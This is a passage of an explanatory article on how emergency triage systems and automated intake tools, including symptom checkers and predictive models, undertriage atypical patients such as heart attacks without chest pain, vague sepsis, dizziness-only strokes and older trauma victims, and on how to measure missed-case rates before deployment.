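# How automated triage and screening systems underrate atypical patients, and how to measure it before deployment

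## What undertriage is, how it is counted, and why atypical cases are prone to it

A patient arrives at an emergency department with an acute stroke and needs a clot-dissolving drug quickly. The triage nurse, who has a few minutes and no brain scan, rates the case level IV on a scale where V is the least urgent. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports patients like this from the records of 21 hospitals in Northern California. It also reports patients in septic shock (circulatory collapse caused by infection) who needed a ventilator but whom nurses had rated level III.

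Triage sorts people by how urgently they need care, before anyone has made a diagnosis. Undertriage means giving a case a lower urgency than it needed, and overtriage means giving it a higher one. A later judgement or outcome, called the reference standard, establishes how urgent the case really was. An atypical case is a serious one whose recorded signs differ from those associated with the condition in the triage rules or in a triage model's training data. The usual example is a heart attack without chest pain.

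### The Emergency Severity Index and intake software

The stroke example uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), as do 94% of US emergency departments, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. Patients who need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or an emergency drug, are level I. Those in a high-risk situation, or who are newly confused, in severe pain or in severe distress, are level II. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Two or more make the patient level III, one makes level IV, and none makes level V. All blood tests together count as one resource and a scan counts as another, but tablets, crutches and a physical examination don't count. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs. An adult with a heart rate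 above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% may need a more urgent level.

To separate level II from level III, the nurse has to judge whether a patient who is stable for the moment is in danger, and in an atypical case the danger is hard to recognise. In the California records, the largest group of undertriaged visits had been assigned level III but should have been level II.

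An intake system is software that assigns urgency at first contact, using fixed rules, a trained predictor or a language model. Fixed rules specify which answers lead to which urgency level, much as in the ESI. A trained predictor is a statistical model fitted to past visits with known outcomes, which turns a new patient's age, complaint and vital signs into a score. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, the researchers behind the California study are building two such predictors, one to identify patients likely to need a hospital bed and another to identify those who could go to a fast track. A language model takes a free-text account of the problem and produces an urgency level in words. Symptom checkers, which people use at home before they see anyone, are also intake systems. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Triage Errors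 in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* that these tools allow no physical examination, often have no access to the medical history, and depend entirely on what the user types in.

A hospital turns scores into decisions by treating cases above a threshold as urgent. Lowering the threshold catches more serious cases but also marks more harmless ones as urgent. Every intake system involves this trade-off, even if nobody has written down the threshold.

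### The same misses, divided by different totals

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that a system flags as urgent. The missed-case rate is one minus sensitivity. Both differ from the share of all visits that end in undertriage, and the California study shows how large the difference can be.

Sax and colleagues analyzed 5,315,176 adult visits to Kaiser Permanente's 21 emergency departments in the region from 2016 to 2020, excluding visits where the patient left early or the record was incomplete. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first agreed on a ranked list of treatments and events that the electronic record captures. The top rank included lifesaving interventions and other critical events within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube, a transfusion, admission to intensive care, or death in the department. The next rank included the same events later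 in the stay, plus a second tier of critical drugs. A program then compared each patient's treatments and events with the ESI level the nurse had assigned. Clinicians who had not seen the program's results reviewed 200 records by hand, and their conclusions matched the program's in 96% of them.

| Patients in the denominator | What counts as undertriage | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | Any level lower than the definitions required | 3.3% |
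| Patients with an intervention in the top two ranks | A rating of III, IV or V | 34.1% |
| Patients with an intervention in the top rank | Any rating below I | 60.9% |
| Patients with an intervention in the top rank | A rating of III, IV or V | 14.1% |

The 34.1% is the missed-case rate that goes with a sensitivity of 65.9%. The 3.3% is much lower, mainly because most people who come to an emergency department are not critically ill. The published counts imply that roughly 170,000 of the visits, about 3%, involved an intervention in the top two ranks. Even a department that rated nobody I or II would therefore have missed critical need in only about 3% of its visits, so any system would have a low rate on this measure.

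The 3.3% undertriage rate also combines grave errors with trivial ones. It includes, for example, patients rated IV who turned out to need both a blood test and an X-ray. Under the study's narrower definition, about a third of the undertriaged visits (57,794 of 176,131) were meaningful errors. Even errors involving critical treatments vary in seriousness. About half of the patients rated III who received a second-tier critical drug were given concentrated glucose, and more than half of those people were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a diabetes tablet that can also push blood sugar too low.

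Safety figures for telephone triage also depend on which callers are counted. Nguyen and colleagues cite a systematic review of out-of-hours lines in which triage was safe for 97% of all callers and 89% of callers with urgent problems, but the figure was 46% in studies of high-risk groups. To know how a system handles atypical emergencies, evaluators need the figure for high-risk groups.

Some patients in California were more likely than others to be undertriaged. After adjustment for vital signs, hospital and other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, and Black men had a 41.0% higher risk than White women. Men had a higher risk than women, and people aged 18 to 29 had a higher risk than every older group. The risk was also higher for people from poorer neighbourhoods, people outside Kaiser's own health plan, and those who arrived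 by ambulance or outside office hours. It was 30.3% higher for users of insulin or sulfonylureas, 22.4% higher for people with a heavy burden of other illness, and 36.7% higher for those with a recent stay in intensive care.

These risks compare undertriaged visits with correctly triaged ones, not with all serious illness in the group. People fresh from intensive care are more often critically ill, so they have more chances to be undertriaged even if nurses recognise their emergencies as well as anyone's. The choice of comparison may also help explain why two studies disagree about age. In California, patients over 80 had about a third less risk of undertriage than the youngest adults. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) reported the reverse at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Among patients whom nurses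 had rated III, those aged 70 or over had 1.5 times the youngest adults' odds of belonging in I or II. Among patients rated IV or V, the older group had 2.2 times the odds of belonging in a more urgent level. The studies differ in their hospitals, comparison groups and reference standards, and neither reports a missed-case rate for each age group.

### The 5% norm in trauma surgery

Only trauma care has a widely known limit for undertriage. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal of less than 5% undertriage and describes 25 to 35% overtriage as acceptable. The College reasons that a missed severe injury can kill or disable, whereas needless alarms mostly waste money and staff time, except in a disaster, when they can keep people who need help from getting it. Schellenberg, a trauma surgeon, adds in *Trauma Team Activation* that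 the College monitors the 5% as a limit, while the overtriage range is only what it considers typical.

The 5% is easy to mistake for a missed-case rate. In the matrix method, the calculation that the College offers for hospitals that summon a trauma team, the denominator is everyone for whom the hospital did not call the full team:

- matrix undertriage = severely injured patients without the full team ÷ all patients without the full team
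- missed-case rate = severely injured patients without the full team ÷ all severely injured patients

Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, calculated both measures at five Swedish hospitals before and after the criteria for calling the team changed. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. This was 4.8% by the matrix method (50 of 1,037), which is within the norm, but 53.8% of all severely injured patients (50 of 93). The new criteria cut limited alerts, which call only part of the team and were nearly all for people with minor injuries, from 988 to 531. This shrank the matrix denominator, so matrix undertriage rose to 7.1% (39 of 551), above the limit, even though the missed-case rate fell slightly to 49.4% (39 of 79). Neither change was statistically significant,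 but a hospital that used only the norm would have concluded that safety had worsened.

Another Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, reported 47 undertriaged patients, which gives a rate of 11.2% by the matrix method and a missed-case rate of 28.8% among the severely injured. Compared with Linder's hospitals, its rate is more than twice as high on one measure and about half as high on the other, though it used a slightly different injury score. The missed-case rate is the better measure for atypical patients because adding easy cases to the records cannot improve it.

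### What to score a decision against

*Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a systematic review, starts from the fact that no gold standard for true urgency exists. Researchers have to build a substitute, and each substitute has different flaws.

The California method judges triage by the interventions a patient later received. It suits millions of records because a program can do the counting. But it depends on what doctors did, so a patient whose illness everyone missed may have received no intervention and be counted as correctly triaged. A patient who was stable on arrival and collapsed two hours later can also count as a nurse's error. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the same program to 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, a torn aorta or bleeding around the brain. They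 checked 50 records by hand and agreed with more than 95% of the program's classifications of undertriage or correct triage, but with fewer than half of its classifications of overtriage. Many of the patients it classified as overtriaged had correctly been given level I but had moved to another unit before anyone in the emergency department treated them.

The program may have overcounted undertriage among heart attack patients. It labelled them as undertriaged if they were not rated level I but reached the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked heart arteries, within an hour. The current ESI handbook does not count that procedure as a lifesaving intervention when the circulation is stable, so some of the 60.9% in the table may reflect this disagreement. In the 2025 study, undertriage was associated with delays for some conditions. When patients with a torn aorta were undertriaged,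 doctors ordered the chest scan 8.9 minutes later and a drug to slow the heart 17.6 minutes later. Undertriaged heart attack patients had no meaningful delay, probably because every department in the study has a nurse-led routine for a rapid electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

Cruder outcomes are easier to collect. The systematic review counted death in the department or admission to intensive care as high urgency, and discharge home as low urgency. But someone with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day, and the ESI handbook rates such a patient level I. In trauma care the usual measure is the Injury Severity Score, where 16 or more counts as major. Schellenberg gives the example of a stab wound to the main artery of the thigh. The score may stay low because the injury is in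 one place, but the patient needs blood and an operating theatre at once.

An expert panel can avoid depending on what one hospital did. In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students*, three emergency physicians for each triage system rated 150 patient cards, and the majority set the correct level. No card received three different ratings. Such agreement shows that the experts apply the rules alike, but not that the patient was safe to wait. If the card describes a heart attack as nausea and fatigue and the experts see only the card, their "correct" level will be too low as well.

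Re-scoring at discharge relies on someone who knows how the visit ended. In the Brazilian study, the treating physician entered a second ESI level at the end of each of 96,071 visits. The new levels made clinical sense, because patients moved to a more urgent level had more admissions and critical outcomes than patients whose level stayed the same. But hindsight may make warning signs seem more obvious than they were at triage, and a physician who sends home a patient with an unrecognised heart attack will confirm the nurse's low rating.

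Some teams combine methods. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* used outcomes first and then had clinicians read the chart of every case flagged as mistriaged. Reading only those charts removes cases wrongly counted as mistriaged, but it cannot find a miss where the outcome and the rating agreed. When the illness is atypical, most of these errors hide missed cases, because a less recognisable illness is less likely to appear in the reference standard. Published rates therefore probably understate how often such patients are missed.

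### Why a serious case gets a low score

A low score for a sick patient can come from three different faults, and the repair for one does little for the others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give the mathematics for two of them. They show that a model's expected error in any group, including its missed-case rate, splits into a sum:

error = noise + bias + variance

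Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the recorded information. Bias is the error caused by the difference between the typical trained model's prediction and that best prediction. Variance reflects how much the model would change if developers had trained it on a different sample of past patients.

Noise is the main cause of missed cases when the recorded signs carry too little information. Suppose that 10,000 people come in with nausea and fatigue, that 20 of them are having a heart attack, and that nothing else in the record distinguishes the 20 from the rest. The true risk for each is 0.2%. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of the outcome among the people who receive it, so a perfectly calibrated model gives all 10,000 a score of 0.2%. With a threshold of 2%, it flags none of them, and its missed-case rate in this group is 100%.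 Now suppose that 10,000 other people have chest pain and 500 of them are having a heart attack. The model gives them all a score of 5% and flags them all, so it is calibrated for both groups but catches heart attacks only in the second.

More records of the same kind would not help, since 100,000 visits with 200 heart attacks would still give a risk of 0.2%. Lowering the threshold below 0.2% would catch all 20 heart attacks but would mean treating 10,000 people as urgent. Another measurement would help. If an ECG looked abnormal in 15 of the 20 and in 300 of the others, the risk among those 315 people would be 4.8%, and the same threshold of 2% would catch 15 heart attacks. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, when noise differs between groups, a model without further information can equalise their errors only by predicting worse than it could for some people.

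In other cases the model has the information it needs but still underestimates the group's risk. Imagine 2,000 people over 80 with new confusion, of whom 100 have a serious infection. Their true risk is 5%, but a model trained mainly on younger adults gives them 1% on average. It therefore predicts 20 infections when there were 100, and comparing those totals reveals the error, which the same comparison could not do in the nausea group. The cause may be bias, for instance if the formula adds the same few points for confusion at any age, in which case the developers need a more flexible model. Or it may be variance, because the training data included too few such patients, in which case the developers need data from more of them.

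To find out whether more cases would help, Chen and colleagues suggest training the model on growing samples and plotting the group's error against the number of cases, *n*. The error tends to follow a curve of the form α*n*<sup>−β</sup> + δ, where α and β describe how high it starts and how fast it falls. More cases will help if the error is still falling. Once it has flattened out near δ, the remaining error is bias or noise, and the money should go into a different model or a new measurement.

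The calculation assumes that new patients come from the same population as the training data, and an out-of-distribution case breaks that assumption. For example, a diver who surfaced too fast might arrive hours later at an inland hospital with an aching shoulder and tingling fingers. The intake note mentions the dive, but no visit in the training data involved one. The predictor still gives a low risk, say 0.3%, because the nearest records are of strained shoulders. That number isn't based on an observed frequency for patients like this one, so recalibrating the predictor on the hospital's usual patients would not fix it. It is safer for the system to detect that the input is unfamiliar and pass the case to a person. Such a detector would not help the 20 people with nausea and fatigue, because their records look like thousands that the model has already seen.

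## Serious illness without the textbook complaint

The chief complaint is the main reason for a visit, as staff record it at first contact. It is often only a word or two, such as "chest pain" or "dizziness", and staff usually write it down before anyone has examined the patient. It still influences which questions staff ask next, which tests the patient gets and how long the patient waits. When a heart attack begins with nausea, the patient may get the questions, tests and waiting time suited to an upset stomach.

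### How the complaint steers a case

In Copenhagen, the health professional who answers an emergency or out-of-hours call chooses one entry from a list to describe the problem, such as chest pain, breathing problems or "unclear problem". The recorded entry helps determine which vehicle the service sends. In *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022) examined 5,418 calls about people who went into hospital with a confirmed heart attack within 24 hours. In 24% of the calls, the entry was something other than chest pain. The service sent an ambulance with lights and sirens to 90% of the patients recorded as having chest pain and to 40% of the others.

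Symptom checkers ask questions based on the complaint the user enters, then use the answers to determine the likely diagnoses and the advice. Someone who types "tired and sick" may get questions about food and sleep but none about the jaw or the left arm. If the software never asks about the arm, the record doesn't show that anything is missing. A language model that receives only a one-line complaint lacks the same information.

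People who see the patient later can correct the first entry, but they often read it before forming their own view. Ambulance crews in Copenhagen gave aspirin, a standard early treatment for a heart attack, to 73% of heart attack patients with recorded chest pain and 37% of those without. These figures exclude patients for whom aspirin might be unsafe. The call-taker's entry may explain some of the difference, but the crews also examined the patients themselves, and a heart attack without chest pain is hard to recognise in person too.

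An emergency department may never learn that it sent a patient home with the wrong diagnosis if the patient then goes to a different hospital. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, 2014) therefore searched linked records from nine US states for adults admitted with a stroke who had been sent home from an emergency department in the previous 30 days. They counted the earlier visit as a probable miss if it had ended with a diagnosis of harmless headache or dizziness. This method can't find patients who never reached a hospital again.

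Patients with a vague complaint can also be at greater risk than those with a well-known one. *More emergency patients presenting with chest pain* cites figures from northern Denmark showing that 2.1% of people who made an emergency call about chest pain died within 30 days. The death rate was four to six times as high for calls recorded as "breathing difficulty" or "unclear problem". Fast treatment may partly explain the lower rate for chest pain.

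### Heart attacks without chest pain

The largest body of evidence comes from a US registry. Canto, Shlipak and colleagues (2000), in *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction*, studied 434,877 confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 hospitals between 1994 and 1998. A third of the patients had no chest pain when they arrived. They had waited an average of 7.9 hours before coming in, compared with 5.3 hours for patients with pain. At admission, doctors had confirmed the heart attack in only 22% of those without pain, compared with 50% of those with it. A quarter of the patients without pain received a clot-dissolving drug or an emergency procedure to open the blocked artery, compared with three quarters of those with pain. In hospital, 23.3% of patients without pain died, compared with 9.3% of those with pain.

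The patients without pain were seven years older on average and more often had diabetes or heart failure. After adjustment for such differences, their odds of dying were still 2.2 times those of patients with pain. Treatment has improved since the 1990s, but *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* describes a more recent registry in which 1.3% of patients with typical chest pain died in hospital, compared with 9.0% of those with no pain in the chest or upper abdomen.

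It is less clear how many of these deaths better triage would prevent. *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, a study of heart attacks that lack the most recognisable ECG pattern, attributes part of the worse outcome to a longer wait for invasive treatment. Møller and colleagues used statistical models to estimate the effects of different care in Copenhagen. Sending an emergency ambulance to every heart attack patient without chest pain did not improve expected survival. Giving aspirin to all such patients who did travel by emergency ambulance lowered expected deaths within 30 days from 12.8% to 7.4%, with no clear benefit after a year. The 30-day estimate may overstate the benefit, because crews may have given aspirin to patients who were easier to recognise and less ill. The study also included only people who had a heart attack, so it did not measure the harm of giving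 aspirin to someone who is bleeding.

Women having a heart attack arrive without chest pain more often than men. In a later analysis of the same registry, with more than 1.1 million patients, 42.0% of women and 30.7% of men arrived without it (Canto, Rogers and colleagues, 2012, *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*). Age explains much of the difference, since women tend to be older when they have a heart attack. After adjustment, women under 45 had 1.30 times the odds of arriving without chest pain compared with men their age, while the odds were almost the same for both sexes from age 75.

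Yet the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint statement by international cardiology societies, describes chest pain as about equally sensitive in women and men. It discourages the words "typical" and "atypical", because symptoms labelled atypical are more common among women being evaluated for a heart attack and the label may delay their diagnosis. The disagreement may arise because a registry depends on what staff wrote down. If a woman mentions nausea before chest pressure, staff may record her as a case of nausea, and the triage rules and software will then treat her as one.

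### Sepsis, stroke and bleeding around the brain

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Staff look for fever and an obvious source of infection, suggested by symptoms such as a cough or painful urination. About 30% of the emergency patients in *Septic patients without obvious signs of infection at baseline* had neither kind of clue or only vague ones. Their outcomes were worse, even though their organs appeared less affected at first. The same paper cites an American hospital where 37% of 654 septic patients had vague symptoms. Those patients waited 1.6 hours for antibiotics after the first sign of shock, compared with 0.8 hours for patients with clear symptoms of infection, and 34% died in hospital, compared with 16%. In Sweden, *Longer time to antibiotics and higher mortality among septic patients* (Wallgren, Antonsson and colleagues, 2016) also found longer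 waits for antibiotics and a higher death rate among people whose recorded complaint was "decreased general condition".

In the American data, vague symptoms still doubled the odds of death after adjustment, while the time to antibiotics made no detectable difference. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the delay caused these deaths. Vague symptoms may partly reflect frailty or a poor response to infection. In that case, studies that ignore symptoms would overstate the benefit of faster antibiotics.

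Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a study of 29,647 patients at 67 Michigan hospitals. They counted antibiotics as timely if patients with low blood pressure got them within three hours and other patients within five. Patients who reported fever or chills before they arrived had about 30% higher odds of timely antibiotics, and patients with vomiting, diarrhoea or abdominal pain had almost 20% lower odds. After adjustment for symptoms, 18.9% of patients treated in time died within 30 days, compared with 21.0% of those treated late. Among patients with low blood pressure, the difference was under one percentage point and could have been chance, but Conlon and colleagues note that even the late group mostly got antibiotics fairly soon. Recognising sepsis with vague symptoms earlier probably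 saves lives, but an effect of about two percentage points is far too small to explain the gap between 34% and 16%.

More than half of the Michigan patients had felt feverish or had chills before they came in, but only 23% had a temperature above 38 °C in their first two hours at the hospital. This suggests that including a question about fever at home, in either nurse-led or automated intake, is a simple way to find patients whom a temperature reading would miss.

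Most people know stroke by a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech. Strokes at the back of the brain often cause dizziness instead. According to *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke*, 47 to 75% of these patients are dizzy, but stroke accounts for only 3.2 to 5.5% of emergency visits for dizziness. *Hyperacute assessment of vertigo in suspected stroke* cites a systematic review in which emergency departments initially missed 17% of all strokes and 40% of those with dizziness as the only symptom. Dizziness raised the odds of misdiagnosis 14-fold compared with weakness and other movement problems.

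Stroke may be more common among dizzy patients than these figures imply. In studies that gave every dizzy patient an MRI scan, 24% had had a stroke. Those hospitals may have seen sicker patients, but the lower figures could also result from doctors in ordinary care mistaking strokes for inner-ear problems and sending patients home.

The recorded complaint was often unhelpful for two other emergencies as well. Among the 5,929 patients in their 2025 study, Sax and colleagues looked for the textbook symptom in the first two complaints that staff had listed:

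| Condition | Textbook complaint | Patients with it on record | Patients rated ESI III or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major heart attack | Chest pain | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Torn aorta | Chest pain | 47.9% | 30.4% |
| Bleeding around the brain | Headache | 45.8% | 39.2% |

Nurses gave low ratings most often for the conditions in which the textbook complaint was least common. With only three conditions, this is weak evidence that the missing complaint caused the low rating. Some patients with bleeding around the brain are too confused or drowsy to report a headache, and their confusion or drowsiness should itself lead to a high urgency rating.

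### Symptom checkers given the same heart attacks

*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested how software handles such cases. The researchers took the notes of 100 consecutive heart attack patients treated at a London hospital in 2020. In April 2021, they typed each patient's age, sex and symptoms into eight free symptom checkers. Seven of the eight gave triage advice, which counted as correct only if it told the user to contact the emergency services or was the most urgent advice the checker could give.

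The checkers gave correct advice in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 55% to 91%. The average was 53% for atypical patients, whom the study defined as those with burning chest pain or no chest pain, and 34% for atypical women. For typical patients, Wallace and colleagues give 84% in the paper's summary and 88% in its results. The 88% is almost certainly right, because only that figure is consistent with the overall 83%. The 84% matches a different result, the share of typical patients for whom a heart attack was among a checker's first five diagnoses.

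These averages come from only 16 atypical patients, five of them women. The seven checkers gave those women 35 pieces of advice, of which 12 (34%) were correct. Replacing one of the women with another patient could have changed that figure by up to 20 percentage points. The checkers probably did handle atypical heart attacks worse, since the overall gap is large and they also did worse on atypical men than on typical men, but the study can't establish how much worse. Every patient in the study had a heart attack, so a checker that sent every user to hospital would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how many false alarms the better checkers would raise.

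The checkers gave sufficiently urgent advice in 83% of cases but ranked the correct diagnosis, heart attack, first in only 48%. To protect atypical patients, developers can therefore base the advice on which dangerous conditions remain possible, even when a harmless one is more likely.

In a newer audit, *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) looked for differences between the sexes. They wrote four case descriptions and entered each into three systems, once for a man in his forties and once for a woman of the same age. One case was a suspected heart attack with chest pressure. Another involved fatigue, nausea, breathlessness and pain in the jaw and upper back, but no chest pain.

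For the case without chest pain, Docus AI rated the probability of a heart attack or a similar heart emergency as high for the man and moderate for the woman. It explained the man's rating by stating that such symptoms occur "especially in males", but wrote "especially in women" in the woman's report. Isabel Healthcare ranked a heart attack first for the woman and third for the man, the reverse of its ranking for the case with chest pressure. Ada Health's estimates depended much more on the symptoms than on the patient's sex. With chest pressure, Ada put the chance of a heart attack at 5 in 10 for the man and 4 in 10 for the woman. Without chest pressure, the estimates fell to 6 in 100 and 3 in 100, and Ada ranked hyperventilation (overbreathing) first for both.

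Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case once and always entered the man first, so they can't tell a sex difference from ordinary variation between runs. A lower probability for the woman isn't necessarily an error either. The registries measured how many women with a heart attack lack chest pain, but a symptom checker has to estimate the chance that a woman with these symptoms is having a heart attack. If heart attacks are rarer among women in their forties than among men of that age, a correct estimate may well be lower for the woman. But a risk of 3 in 100 is still high for something that can kill within hours. Ada recommended urgent care for hyperventilation and emergency care for a heart attack, which was lower on its list. The safer design would base its advice on the possible heart attack.

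### An early ECG on broad criteria

In the example of 10,000 people with nausea and fatigue, only another measurement could separate the 20 having heart attacks from the rest. Emergency departments already have one, the ECG, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a doctor to perform it. They aim to do it within ten minutes of arrival, usually before a doctor has seen the patient, so reception or triage staff need criteria for choosing who gets one.

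In *Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG* (2017), Yiadom, Baugh and colleagues compared seven US emergency departments over one year. They counted a major heart attack as missed if the patient did not have an ECG within 15 minutes, and they excluded people who arrived with a diagnosis or a suspicious ECG from elsewhere. Of 407 heart attacks among nearly half a million visits, the departments missed 52, or 12.8%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

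| Department | First contact for walk-in patients | Heart attacks missed | Patients given an early ECG | Early ECGs per heart attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check-in kiosk | 32.6% | 7.8% | 348 |
| 2 | Clerk | 21.7% | 12.6% | 311 |
| 3 | Clerk | 20.0% | 19.2% | 219 |
| 4 | Triage nurse | 11.5% | 13.1% | 156 |
| 5 | Greeter | 6.8% | 13.2% | 114 |
| 6 | Clerk | 5.6% | 9.3% | 82 |
| 7 | Triage nurse | 3.4% | 3.4% | 20 |

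The department with the kiosk missed the most heart attacks, 14 out of 43. The median wait for an ECG was 87 minutes for the patients it missed and 7 minutes for the others. This doesn't prove that the kiosk was at fault, because the department was also by far the largest of the seven, had the fewest heart attacks per visitor, and was the only one with a kiosk.

Longer lists of criteria did not reliably help. All seven departments' criteria included some atypical symptoms, and the best and worst departments each used only three of Yiadom and colleagues' five types of criteria. Department 3 used all five and gave early ECGs to the largest share of its patients, yet it missed a fifth of its heart attacks. Department 6 gave them to half as large a share and missed far fewer. How well staff applied the criteria may have mattered more than which criteria were on the list.

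Across the seven departments, staff performed 51,815 early ECGs and found 355 heart attacks, or about 146 ECGs for each. The true number may be higher, because department 7's published range of uncertainty implies several times as many false alarms as its published count. If the range is correct, the average is nearer 170. Extending the criteria to vaguer complaints would require more tests per case. In the nausea and fatigue example, the ECG looked abnormal in only 15 of the 20 heart attacks, so testing all 10,000 people would take 667 ECGs for each heart attack found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many staff are free to do and read the tests, and on what care other patients would wait for in the meantime.

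Glickman and colleagues published a rule in 2012 for deciding which emergency patients should have an immediate ECG. Inoue, Mizobe and colleagues (2023), in *Factors for delays in door-to-balloon time ≤ 90 min*, studied a hospital near Tokyo that had introduced its own rule specifically to stop delays for patients without chest pain. Everyone with chest pain or palpitations was to have an ECG within five minutes, as was anyone over 45 with pain in the upper abdomen or around the heart, or with nausea but no diarrhoea.

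Heart attack patients whose main complaint was not chest pain still waited longer for treatment, despite a triage rule meant to help them. Among 190 people with a major heart attack, reopening the artery took more than 90 minutes from arrival for 21 of the 39 such patients (54%), compared with 30 of the 151 with chest pain (20%). Inoue and colleagues suspect human factors, such as experienced nurses trusting their own judgement over the rule. A simpler explanation may be that at least 25 of the 39 had complaints the rule did not cover: nine were breathless, eight had fainted, five had difficulty moving and three had numb arms. A hospital can find such gaps by checking its rule against the recorded complaints of its own past heart attack patients.

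A low triage rating may do less harm when nurses can order a test by protocol. In the study by Sax and colleagues, nurses could order the ECG for heart attacks this way, and the order typically came within five minutes of arrival, whatever the triage level. Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain got head scans only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically. They also waited 33.3 minutes longer for an order for a drug to lower their blood pressure, though doctors disagree about how much this helps after such a bleed. (The summary box at the front of the paper swaps the 33.3-minute figure with the 17.6-minute drug delay for a torn aorta.) Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta also spent 64 minutes longer in the department.

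The study found no delay for heart attacks partly because its definition of undertriage included patients rated below level I who reached the catheter laboratory within an hour. Hardly anyone gets there that quickly without an early ECG, so the definition counted many of the fastest patients as undertriaged. A typical wait of under five minutes could also hide long waits among the fifth of heart attack patients with no recorded chest pain. The protocol probably protects patients whose complaint triggers it, but these data can't show whether it protects the others.

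Some evidence supports the same approach in sepsis. In Michigan, Conlon and colleagues found that patients with low blood pressure were more likely to get timely antibiotics at hospitals where nurses could start the sepsis protocol themselves. Fewer than half of the hospitals allowed this.

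## Vital signs that look normal, and devices that misread them

Heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation don't depend on how patients describe their symptoms, so measuring them should make a vague complaint matter less. Triage rules usually compare these measurements with fixed cut-offs. For example, US rules for ambulance crews long treated a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) below 90 mmHg as a sign of shock in any injured adult. A fixed cut-off works if patients have similar usual values and the device measures them correctly, but many patients' usual values differ, and some devices read too high.

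### The same reading from a different starting point

When someone bleeds internally, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow, which keeps the blood pressure up until the person has lost a lot of blood. Older people often have higher blood pressure, so a reading that looks normal may already be a steep drop for them. Many also take beta-blockers, which are heart and blood-pressure drugs that stop the heart from speeding up. *Undertriage in geriatric trauma* (Koch, Becker and colleagues, 2025) gives both as reasons why standard cut-offs fail in old age.

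A hypothetical 78-year-old man usually has a systolic pressure of 155 mmHg and a heart rate of about 60 because he takes a beta-blocker. He falls, breaks his pelvis and bleeds. His pressure drops to 115 and his heart rate rises to 75. For patients aged 65 or older, the current US criteria for suspected shock, as the Mississippi State Department of Health lists them, are a systolic pressure below 110 or a heart rate higher than the systolic pressure. He meets neither, although his pressure has fallen by 40 mmHg.

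Death rates also suggest that one blood pressure cut-off doesn't suit all ages. Heffernan and colleagues (2010), in *Normal presenting vital signs are unreliable in geriatric blunt trauma victims*, found that deaths rose below a pressure of 110 mmHg in older patients but only below 95 in young ones. Brown, Gestring and colleagues (2015), in *Systolic blood pressure criteria in the National Trauma Triage Protocol*, found that older patients with a pressure between 90 and 109 had about the same odds of dying as those below the old cut-off of 90.

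Trauma rules also include how the injury happened. Most count crashes, high falls and penetrating wounds, but not falls from standing height, which can still break a pelvis or cause bleeding inside the skull. In Koch's study, 87% of the patients aged 70 or over had fallen, compared with 38% of the younger ones. *Under-triage of older trauma patients in prehospital care* (Alshibani, Alharbi and Conroy, 2021) cites research from 1996 in which the criteria missed 5% of serious gunshot injuries but 94% of serious injuries from falls.

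Head injuries are especially easy to miss. The brain shrinks with age, which leaves room for blood to collect before the patient becomes drowsy. Crews rate alertness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 (fully alert). *Prehospital undertriage of older injured patients in western Switzerland* found a particularly high risk of undertriage in older women with a low-energy fall, a head injury and a score of 13 or more.

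Koch and colleagues measured how often hospitals miss such patients. They followed 3,753 injured people taken by ambulance to 12 leading trauma centres in Germany and Switzerland in the winter of 2020–21. Afterwards they checked each patient aged 70 or over against a list of signs that the patient had needed a trauma team, such as a very severe injury, a blood transfusion or death within 24 hours. Of the 1,371 older patients, 288 had at least one of these signs, but a trauma team had not met 155 of them, a missed-case rate of 53.8%.

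That rate partly reflects a broad reference standard. For 62 of the 288 patients, the only sign that they needed the team was treatment in intensive care, which an older person may need because of other illnesses. Koch and colleagues also don't give a missed-case rate for younger patients, so the 53.8% doesn't show how much age contributes. But they report that hospitals called the team for 15.8% of older patients and 31.8% of younger ones, even though the older group had slightly higher injury scores.

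### What age-specific criteria gain and cost

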